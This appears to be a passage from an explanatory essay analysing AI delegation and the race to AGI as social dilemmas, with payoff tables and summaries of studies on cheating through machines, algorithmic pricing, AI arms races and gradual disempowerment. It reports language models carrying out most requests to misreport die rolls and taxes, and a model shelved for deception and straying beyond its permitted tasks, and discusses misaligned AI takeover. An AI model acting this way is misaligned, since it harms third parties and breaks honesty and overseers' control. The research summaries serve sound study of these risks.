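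Players nevertheless delegated about 40% of their decisions. One reason may be that they had to write a short justification for any decision they made themselves.

Participants delegated slightly more often when the other player couldn't see it (41% of the time, compared with 38%). Hiding it helped because people who didn't know whether they were facing ChatGPT behaved as they did towards a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the other player's cooperation from 49% to 56% increases the payoff of the player whom ChatGPT represents by about 0.3. Dvorak and colleagues warn that requiring people to disclose their use of AI could therefore reduce cooperation unless people are also given reason to trust the AI more.

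The experiment used an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, and players got no feedback between games. People who met the same generous AI repeatedly might learn to trust it or to exploit it.

### Asking a machine to cheat

A more obedient AI can harm people outside the game. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

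| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie, as when they turn a dial towards profit instead of telling the machine to "report a six when I roll a two".

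The last figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The researchers then let people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. In the die-roll task, people didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible across this task and a second one about tax, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. The language models carried out more of these requests, about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

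In the tax task, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $10 and declared nothing kept an extra $3.50, which the Red Cross lost. In the four-number test, x is positive here and r is zero, since one person's cheating cost the other participants nothing.

Dishonesty may spread between real competitors. A firm whose AI understates its taxes can charge less than an honest rival, which then has a reason to copy it. In the AI race experiment, people were more likely to play unsafely after their rival had done so. The cheating experiments can't show whether dishonesty would spread in the same way, because no participant had a rival.

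Instructions forbidding dishonesty reduced it. The most effective one told the model, at the end of the user's own request, that it was not permitted to misreport. Softer reminders about fairness worked much less well on three of the four models in the die-roll task. A user who wants to cheat won't add such an instruction, so the AI's developer or a regulator would have to. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, and current models may refuse more often. Newer models won't necessarily change how users behave, though, since people used even the extremely simple program with the dial to avoid saying what they wanted.

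### Pricing software at petrol stations

In 2017, software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges.

The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly. Most of the changes came around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins, such as having more ambitious managers. To reduce this problem, they used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

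In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did.

Suppose a station earns 8 cents a litre. A 28% rise adds about 2.2 cents, so the two stations gain and a driver pays about €1.12 more for 50 litres.

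If these margins stand for each station's profit, and 100 is the profit when neither adopts, then T, R and S are all 100 and P is 128. Adopting never hurts a station, and it raises profit at drivers' expense if the rival adopts too. The stations are in a harmony game, and neither would want a rule banning the software. If the software costs money, a station that buys it alone loses, and the game becomes a stag hunt in which buying is the cooperative choice.

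This is only a sketch, because the study measured the average margin across each two-station market. When only one station adopted, it could have gained at the other's expense without changing that average. Higher prices may also have reduced sales.

Stations without local competitors saw no increase. Better demand forecasts, like those in Gans's model, should help a station whether or not it has a rival nearby. This difference therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, although it doesn't show how.

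Simulations suggest that it may matter whether rivals use the same software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) had pairs of pricing algorithms compete for 250,000 rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level only when both sellers used a type of algorithm called UCB, which favours prices that look promising or that it has rarely tried. Pairs of different algorithms almost always settled close to competitive prices. If real pricing software behaves similarly, two petrol stations that buy their pricing software from the same supplier could push up prices without communicating. But a station that changed its price ten times a day would take about 68 years to complete 250,000 rounds, so the software would have to learn much faster or be trained elsewhere first.

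People may also stop using the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports on laboratory markets in which participants could adopt a pricing algorithm at the start of each of several games. Some could override it, while others had to give it full control. Many adopted it at first, but fewer did as they gained experience. Prices started higher when adopters gave up all control, then fell in later games, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithm encouraged collusion.

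The laboratory result is reassuring about markets where sellers can easily change their minds. But German petrol stations and their brands had also chosen their software, so the laboratory result doesn't overturn the petrol result. A station can observe its rival's prices for years, so both have more time to learn that high prices are profitable.

### AI-written job applications

Job applicants also compete with each other, and a good cover letter used to take them time to write. This made the letter useful to employers. If able people can write a well-tailored letter more easily than less able people, the letter is evidence of the writer's ability. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal.

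Suppose an able applicant and a less able one want the same job, which is worth 3 units of effort to each. Writing a tailored letter takes the able applicant 1 unit. It would take the less able one 4, more than the job is worth, so they send a standard letter. The employer can't see ability directly and hires whoever sends the tailored letter. The able applicant ends up with a net gain of 2 and the other with 0.

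In this version, an AI writes equally good letters for free. If both letters are tailored, the employer picks at random. Each cell gives the able applicant's payoff first.

| Job applications | Less able applicant writes alone | Less able applicant uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicant writes alone | 2, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Able applicant uses AI | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Using AI is the dominant strategy for both applicants. The more able applicant's payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, while the less able applicant's rises from 0 to 1.5. This isn't a social dilemma between the two, because the less able applicant is better off.

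The employer now hires the wrong person half the time. If the able applicant is worth 4 more to the employer, the employer loses 2 on average. The applicants gain 1 between them because neither spends effort on letters, so the three together lose 1. If the difference in ability is worth only 1, the employer loses 0.5 on average and the three together gain 0.5. Two able applicants competing only against each other would both be better off with AI, since their careful letters had given neither an advantage.

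Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a real labour market and found that written applications lost their value as signals once AI could produce them easily. They estimated that employers would then hire able workers less often.

Each AI writes the letter its user wants, so a court has no failure to penalise. Employers can limit the loss by relying more on past work, references or supervised tests, but these cost money and may shut out people new to a profession.

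### Who gained, who lost, and how far it carries over

None of these studies shows competitors choosing to delegate and all ending up worse off than if nobody had. This is only weak evidence against the dilemma view, because most of the laboratory players couldn't take business from each other, and they played for small sums in a single session. The petrol study has much higher stakes, but it measures margins, which rise when rivals stop competing. It was unlikely to find competitors harming each other, as two law firms would if they drove down each other's fees.

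| Case | Game among the delegators | Effect on outsiders | How far the result carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip bargaining | Possibly a dilemma of too little delegation, but the evidence is weak | None in the game | To deals that need both sides' consent, if people don't mind facing an AI |
| Collective-risk games | A stag hunt over paying; the researchers decided who delegated | None in the game | To machines that their owners can't change midway |
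| ChatGPT in two-player games | In the prisoner's dilemma, the user lost and the other player gained | None in the game | To people's first reactions to AI, but poorly to AI that puts its user first |
| Cheating through a machine | No effect on each other | The Red Cross lost what cheats kept | To reports that nobody checks; untested among rivals |
| Petrol pricing | Harmony, or a stag hunt if the software is costly | Drivers paid more | Already a real market; most relevant where a few sellers meet every day |
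| Job applications | Using AI is dominant; able applicants lose and less able ones gain | Employers choose less well | Already a real market; most relevant where writing was the main evidence of ability |

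## Is holding back in each state's or developer's own interest?

States and AI developers compete for more than customers, and some of the failures they risk could hurt everyone. They have to decide whether to let AI make military or government decisions and, separately, whether to race to build more capable AI, which increasingly means letting AI do the research. A government could keep AI away from its missiles and still spend heavily on building more capable AI.

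### Letting machines decide when to fire

The sceptic has a good case about weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, has argued that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid AI they can't rely on. A weapon that picks the wrong target may kill the troops it was meant to protect. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which identify and track targets automatically, shot down two jets from their own side, one British and one American, killing three aircrew.

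Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who discusses these accidents in *Army of None* (2018), also explains why armies might delegate anyway. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so a side that waits for a person's approval could lose to one that doesn't. Scharre compares this to high-speed share trading, where programs react to each other faster than people can step in.

Suppose that reacting faster than the enemy is worth 3 to a state, and reacting more slowly costs it 5, because the enemy's first strike may destroy the forces that would have answered it. If both sides delegate, neither is faster, but both have accidents. With these invented numbers, the game depends on how much a state's accidents cost it:

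| Cost of own accidents | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −5 | Stag hunt |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | −6 | −5 | Harmony |

A state will not delegate first if accidents would reduce its payoff by more than 3, but against an enemy that has already delegated, it will hold back only if they would reduce its payoff by more than 5. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger before either side has delegated than after one has.

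Accidents can also hurt the other side, especially if they start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe three ways that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Fast autonomous weapons might knock out a country's command systems, a danger they cite from Horowitz. AI might find hidden missiles and submarines, so their owner fears losing them and gets ready to fire sooner. And AI that advises commanders might escalate, or leave leaders too little time to call each other. They add that AI could reduce these risks if it made calmer decisions than people do.

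In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections to check this, which suggests each side thought it was better off keeping people in control anyway, at least for that decision.

Governments face less competitive pressure to delegate most civilian decisions to AI. A government that has officials check an AI's decisions on welfare claims may pay more for staff, but no foreign rival can exploit the delay. If it checks too little, that is more likely because the harm from wrong rejections falls on claimants than because of foreign competition.

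### The case for racing

Many supporters of racing accept that advanced AI is dangerous but argue that if their own country or company doesn't build it, somebody worse will. The usual goal of the race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Supporters think AGI would give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, so a small lead could quickly become a large one.

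Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write the argument as a prisoner's dilemma:

| Race to AGI | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

They then change the payoffs in three steps. The numbers are only rankings and don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

| What they assume | T | R | P | S | Game |
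|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters of racing believe | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt |
| Cooperation also makes mutual restraint safer | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

For the first change, they list five kinds of catastrophe: misaligned AI taking over, people misusing aligned AI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Alignment directly prevents only the first. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the systems at each level before better ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if a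 developer would lose too much by stopping when a model fails them.

Winning might be worth less because a small lead may not be enough to dominate rivals. A rival could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it, and a leader that loses control of its AI gains no advantage.

These two changes add little to the case against racing. After the second, racing is no longer strictly dominant, because racing and holding back both give 3 against a restrained rival. But racing still gives 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races, so a state never loses by racing and sometimes gains. The last change, which raises R from 3 to 5, is the one that matters. It assumes that states can cooperate on safety and check that the other side is keeping its promises, which is a large part of what supporters of racing doubt.

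If the numbers in the final game are taken literally, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that holding back also raises that chance, because racing persuades the rival that it has to race too. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a state whose rival races could do worse by racing than by holding back, and holding back would then be its better choice whatever the rival did.

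Threats could also change the game. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The threat lowers T because a state that races alone may lose its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could delay progress but not stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If cyberattacks stopped working, states would have to threaten missile strikes instead.

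### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the US to race also make a race extremely dangerous, so states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this argument with a model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win.

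The 15% figure is loosely based on surveys. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters as bad as extinction.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by C. Suppose the states are evenly matched and W is 1, so a safe loss is worth 0. With the paper's main setting for how much speed matters, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

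| Cost of catastrophe, C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

Once C is above about 1.6, a state should pause if its rival does. Above about 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races.

The gap is wide because a state that pauses alone reduces the danger only slightly. If its rival is racing, pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12% and lowers the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%. If the rival has paused, pausing too cuts the chance of catastrophe from 12% to zero. The risk of a shared catastrophe therefore gives each state a strong reason to want a joint pause but a much weaker reason to pause alone.

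Whether holding back is in a leader's interest depends largely on how bad they think defeat would be, and anything that makes defeat less frightening makes restraint easier. With W set to 1, C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. For a leader who thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction, C is 0 and racing is the dominant strategy. If the loser would still get 30% of the value of winning, the two switching points fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

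An unequal race can end differently. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The leader holds back in its own interest, but this doesn't prevent a race.

The model assumes that if both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, with no chance of losing control. This assumption favors pausing, and it describes a slow and perfectly safe project better than a ban. R would be lower if a pause left some of the risk in place, or if neither state ever got the benefits.

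Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, polls, summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The polls measure public opinion, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so neither is good evidence that governments now put C above 1.6, let alone 8.9.

Two publications from RAND, a US research institute, describe how risk could make cooperation possible. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

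### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way. Two states are each able to deploy AGI, which costs the first to do so I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the first state gets a prize V. Otherwise both suffer ruin, which costs each of them D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

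- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 85%, I is 1, the damage from a catastrophe (D) is 100 and the prize (V) is 10. The first state to deploy expects −7.5 and the second −15, so each would rather go first, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". With these values of π, I and D, it runs from about 1.2 to 18.8. If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 178, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which states race even though they expect to lose by it.

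This result comes from comparing going first with going second. It leaves out the possibility that both wait. Suppose that waiting together is worth 0 to each, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first:

| Prize V | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15.15 | 0 | −15.08 | −15 | Harmony |
| 10 | −7.5 | 0 | −11.25 | −15 | Stag hunt |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −7 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
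| 40 | 18 | 0 | 1.5 | −15 | Deadlock |

The suicide region is a stag hunt throughout, so a state would rather wait if it were sure its rival would too. Tan replies that the rival is already racing and won't stop, so mutual waiting is irrelevant. This reasonably describes a race in its last weeks, but it is a poor reason to rule out an agreement years earlier.

Tan's model also differs from Roussel's in that pausing alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival deploys at the same moment with the same risk. In Roussel's model, the careful state might still win, so its caution removes three percentage points of risk. That small reduction is why a large enough C makes pausing dominant in Roussel's model, while no value of D does so in Tan's.

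The risk of catastrophe can even give a state a reason to hurry. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 90% and its rival's with probability 85%, going first reduces the expected harm from a catastrophe by 5 when the harm, D, is 100 and by 50 when D is 1,000. The developer most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to build AGI first. Both states can believe that their own AGI would be safer than their rival's.

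Tan suggests two ways to reduce the pressure. One is to make the first state post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To align private and social interests, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan admits nobody could pay. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 48% of it, but rivals seem unlikely to agree to split world-changing power almost equally, or to trust each other to do so afterwards. A smaller share would still help.

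### States that care about being ahead

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) derives a dilemma from the simpler assumption that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where the positive number ψ measures rivalry. This fits the view in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states seek to preserve their relative power because they can't count on anyone else to protect them.

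If a state gives up one unit of capability to do safety work, its security falls by 1 whatever its rival does, so neither state will do the work voluntarily. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. But if both states give up a unit, each one's security changes by ψ − 1. When ψ is less than 1, both become less secure, and by the formula alone the game is deadlock.

Their argument includes the danger of misaligned AI, but the formula does not. Suppose each state that races imposes an expected loss of k on both states. Racing then raises a state's payoff by 1 − k, whatever the other does. If both race, each state's payoff changes by 1 − ψ − 2k compared with both holding back. With ψ at 0.5, the game is deadlock if k is 0.1 and a prisoner's dilemma if k is 0.5. If k is more than 1, holding back is dominant.

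A state that cares about relative power therefore loses a lot of security if it pauses alone, but little if its rival pauses too. If ψ is 1, so that only the gap between the states matters, neither loses any security in a joint pause. Both would then want one if there were any risk of catastrophe, provided each could verify that the other had stopped.

### Can rivals slow each other down?

Real rivals can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could trigger a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. Each firm can permanently stop its research at any time. When the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop only if its rival does.

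If the firms see each other's choices immediately, they stop racing by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If they learn of each other's choices only after a delay, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops loses ground before its rival responds. If each firm thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium when trust is low enough.

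Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research improves at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the most capable AI is ahead of it. Suppose that racing makes a firm's profits grow by 20% a year, that its rival's racing shrinks them by 10%, and that firms can stay safe by developing at half speed. The result depends on the yearly risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety:

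- Below 5%, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between 5% and 10%, both may race or both may slow down.
- Above 10%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The 5% and 10% figures come from the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. Two racing firms each grow by 10% a year, so if both slow to half speed, each loses 5 points of growth. A firm that slows down alone loses half of its own 20%, or 10 points. When the danger is between 5% and 10%, slowing down to avoid it is worthwhile if both firms do it, but not if only one does.

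Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. A company can have a more capable model in its laboratory than the one it sells, and its rival may not find out for months. If firms discount future profits by 15% a year and the yearly risk is 5.5%, a slowdown survives only if they discover cheating within about a year. At a yearly risk of 6%, it survives if they discover cheating within about two years. Independent inspectors inside each company could detect cheating sooner, which may do more to sustain a slowdown than trying to convince executives that AI is dangerous.

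### What developers do and what they ask for

Companies sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

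OpenAI's delay supports the sceptic, because customers have little use for a deceptive agent and OpenAI would have shared the blame for the damage. But a company would delay a bad product to avoid its own losses even in a prisoner's dilemma. The delay was also short. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI held back a release, which sacrifices much less than holding back the research behind the next model.

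Company leaders say they would hold back more if their rivals did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

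If these answers are sincere, the situation is a stag hunt, since both men would rather pause if everyone else did. But an executive gives up nothing by promising a pause that depends on every competitor, and a company might still cheat once the others had stopped. Amodei's wish for enforcement suggests he takes the risk of cheating seriously.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow down the most advanced AI. In September, Amodei called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support.

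The employees asked for a way for companies to slow down together, which goes beyond asking their own employers to be careful. They would have little reason to want this if they thought self-interest already kept each company to a safe speed. Their request is therefore evidence that many insiders see a dilemma, though it doesn't show whether they see a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

Critics of government intervention see another motive for holding back, which is that limits on AI development could protect the leading companies from newer competitors and keep their profits high. An agreement to slow down could suit all the companies that sign it even if AI posed no danger, just as two law firms could both gain by agreeing not to cut their fees.

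## Can steps that each suit everyone lead to an outcome that nobody wants?

Delegation to AI can also do harm through many small steps, each of which looks good to everyone at the time. This harm can be harder to notice than that of a race to build AGI, where states and companies can at least see that they are racing.

Suppose ten law firms hire from the same pool of experienced lawyers. Each year, a firm can either train one more junior or save $30,000 by giving the junior's work to an AI. Lawyers often change firms, so if one firm trains fewer of them, all ten later struggle to find people who can spot a bad AI draft. Each time a firm chooses the AI, it eventually costs every one of the ten firms $10,000, including the firm that made the choice.

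A firm that delegates gains 3 in the year it makes the choice, and nobody loses anything that year. If we count only that year's payoffs, the firms are in a harmony game, because delegating is dominant and also best for all ten. The table shows what one firm gets from one year's choices, including the later losses.

| One firm's choice | Other nine hold back | Other nine delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −9 |
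| Delegates | 2 | −7 |

Each firm still does better by 2 if it delegates, whatever the others do, but when all ten delegate, each ends up at −7 when it could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. If the losses take 20 years to appear, the firms' accounts will show only gains until then.

### Short-sightedness needs no rival

Even a firm that foresees everything still delegates, because it gains 3 and bears only 1 of the 10 in later losses.

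If lawyers never change firms, the firm that stopped training them bears the whole later loss of 10. Only a short-sighted firm would then delegate, and it would do so even if it had no competitors.

| Who bears the later loss of 10 | A firm that counts its later losses | A firm that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that delegates | Holds back | Delegates and loses 7 |
| Ten firms, 1 each | Delegates, gains 2 and costs the others 9 | Does the same |

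Better forecasts would fix the problem in the first row but not in the second, where the firms need an agreement, a rule or a tax.

Real cases can mix the two. If the loss of 10 is 20 years away and a firm discounts the future at 5% a year, the loss counts as 3.8 today and the firm holds back. At 7% it counts as 2.6 and the firm delegates. A partner who will retire in ten years may not count it at all. The partner is then passing the loss on to younger colleagues, which is an externality inside the firm, although it makes the firm look short-sighted.

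Writers on social dilemmas often merge the two causes. Weber and Messick, in *Conflicting Interests in Social Life*, describe a social dilemma as a conflict between individuals' short-term interests and their group's longer-term interests, so the two sets of interests differ in both whose they are and their time span. John Platt's *Social Traps* (1973) compares societies to fish that swim into a trap and see no easy way back out, and either cause could lead to such a trap.

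The same merging occurs in arguments about AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls short-sighted policy the main way people could lose power. But it also describes institutions that rationally remove human judgement because it is slow and expensive. If removing it is rational for each institution even in the long run, foresight won't stop them from doing so.

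There is some evidence that individual users are short-sighted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for such harm more favourably than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written. None of this required a rival. However, the researchers note that some people may simply want to defer to the AI.

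### Why institutions need people

The best-known argument that small steps can add up to harm concerns society as a whole. It comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that the sceptic's rough notes were answering. The paper starts from the observation that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people.

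Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this need has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order.

Each act of delegation reduces this need slightly. A tax office that replaces 100 clerks with an AI saves money, and most citizens may be pleased. But the government now depends on 100 fewer people who could object, resign or tell a journalist. The tax office gets the saving, while the whole public shares the loss of influence.

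The loss can also speed up. Suppose a government has 1,000 officials and can't function if 300 of them refuse to work. It replaces them one by one with AI that never refuses.

| Officials replaced | Officials left | Share who must refuse to stop the government |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 100 | 900 | 33% |
| 400 | 600 | 50% |
| 600 | 400 | 75% |
| 700 | 300 | 100% |
| 701 | 299 | They can't stop it |

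The first hundred replacements hardly matter, but the seventh hundred raises the share from 75% to 100%. Yet the manager who makes the 701st replacement has no more reason to hesitate than the manager who made the first.

Like Critch, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions along this path, because those that keep relying on people fall behind. People also stop training for work that they think AI will soon do, which gives employers even more reason to use AI.

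Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state supported people who had lost their wages, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. This is their answer to the suggestion that one institution can make up for another. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares such suggestions to a shell game, because the job of preserving human influence keeps moving to whichever institution nobody is examining.

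Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible shared loss but write down no payoffs, so they can't show that it exceeds the gains from delegation. In their milder scenario, people grow richer and get better public services but have less say in how society develops. Some people might prefer that to the present, and for them the game would be deadlock. In the harsher scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, people struggle to meet basic needs, and almost everyone would wish they had all held back.

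Their proposed remedies include taxing income from AI and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They admit that these measures sacrifice some of AI's benefits, so companies have a reason to evade them. If only one country adopted them, it could also lose economic power to other countries.

### How reliance and skill affect each other

A lawyer can lose skill by relying on AI even without any competition. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one learner who does many similar tasks. The learner's skill is θ and the share of tasks delegated is p, both between 0 and 1. The AI's skill is θₐ. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

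- dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]
- dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the learner's skill grows through practice on the tasks they keep and decays through delegation, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, (1 − θ)² measures the learner's errors and (1 − θₐ)² the AI's. Delegation rises when the AI makes fewer errors than the learner and falls when it makes more, and κ sets how quickly it changes.

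If the share delegated never changes, skill settles at a single level. With Δ = 2, a learner who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of about 0.54. When the share adapts to results, the learner ends up in one of two stable states, either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything.

Small differences at the start can determine whether someone keeps a skill or loses it. In the paper's main settings (θₐ = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), a junior lawyer with a skill of 0.4 who initially delegates 10% of tasks overtakes the AI, then relies on it less and less. A second lawyer with the same skill initially delegates 30%. Their skill peaks at about 0.43, below the AI's, so their reliance keeps growing and the skill eventually disappears.

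The second lawyer does better at first, with an average error of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for an equally skilled lawyer without AI. In the long run, the second lawyer's average error is 0.25, while that of the lawyer without AI approaches zero. Huang and Vishnoi prove that any learner who starts out less skilled than the AI, and uses it, eventually falls behind an identical learner who doesn't. For learners who end up fully skilled, this gap shrinks to zero.

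Better AI makes the unskilled outcome more likely, because fewer learners surpass the AI, but it also makes that outcome less harmful. If the AI's skill is 0.9, the long-run error from delegating everything is only 0.01. The harm could still be large if the AI became unavailable, or if someone had to judge whether its work was correct.

The model also assumes that practice eventually makes everyone perfect, and that learners respond only to current results. Under the second assumption, learners fall into the trap because they are short-sighted, and one who looked ahead could choose to practise. Huang and Vishnoi find similar patterns when they vary the model, for example by letting learners pick up some skill from the AI's answers, but they haven't fitted the model to data on real people.

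Experiments support parts of this argument. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant that the researchers later took away. People asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. Their later performance seemed to depend more on how much they had kept reasoning independently than on how often they had asked for help.

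The most discussed evidence from a real workplace is weaker. After doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, they found adenomas, a type of growth, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients differed between the two periods, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

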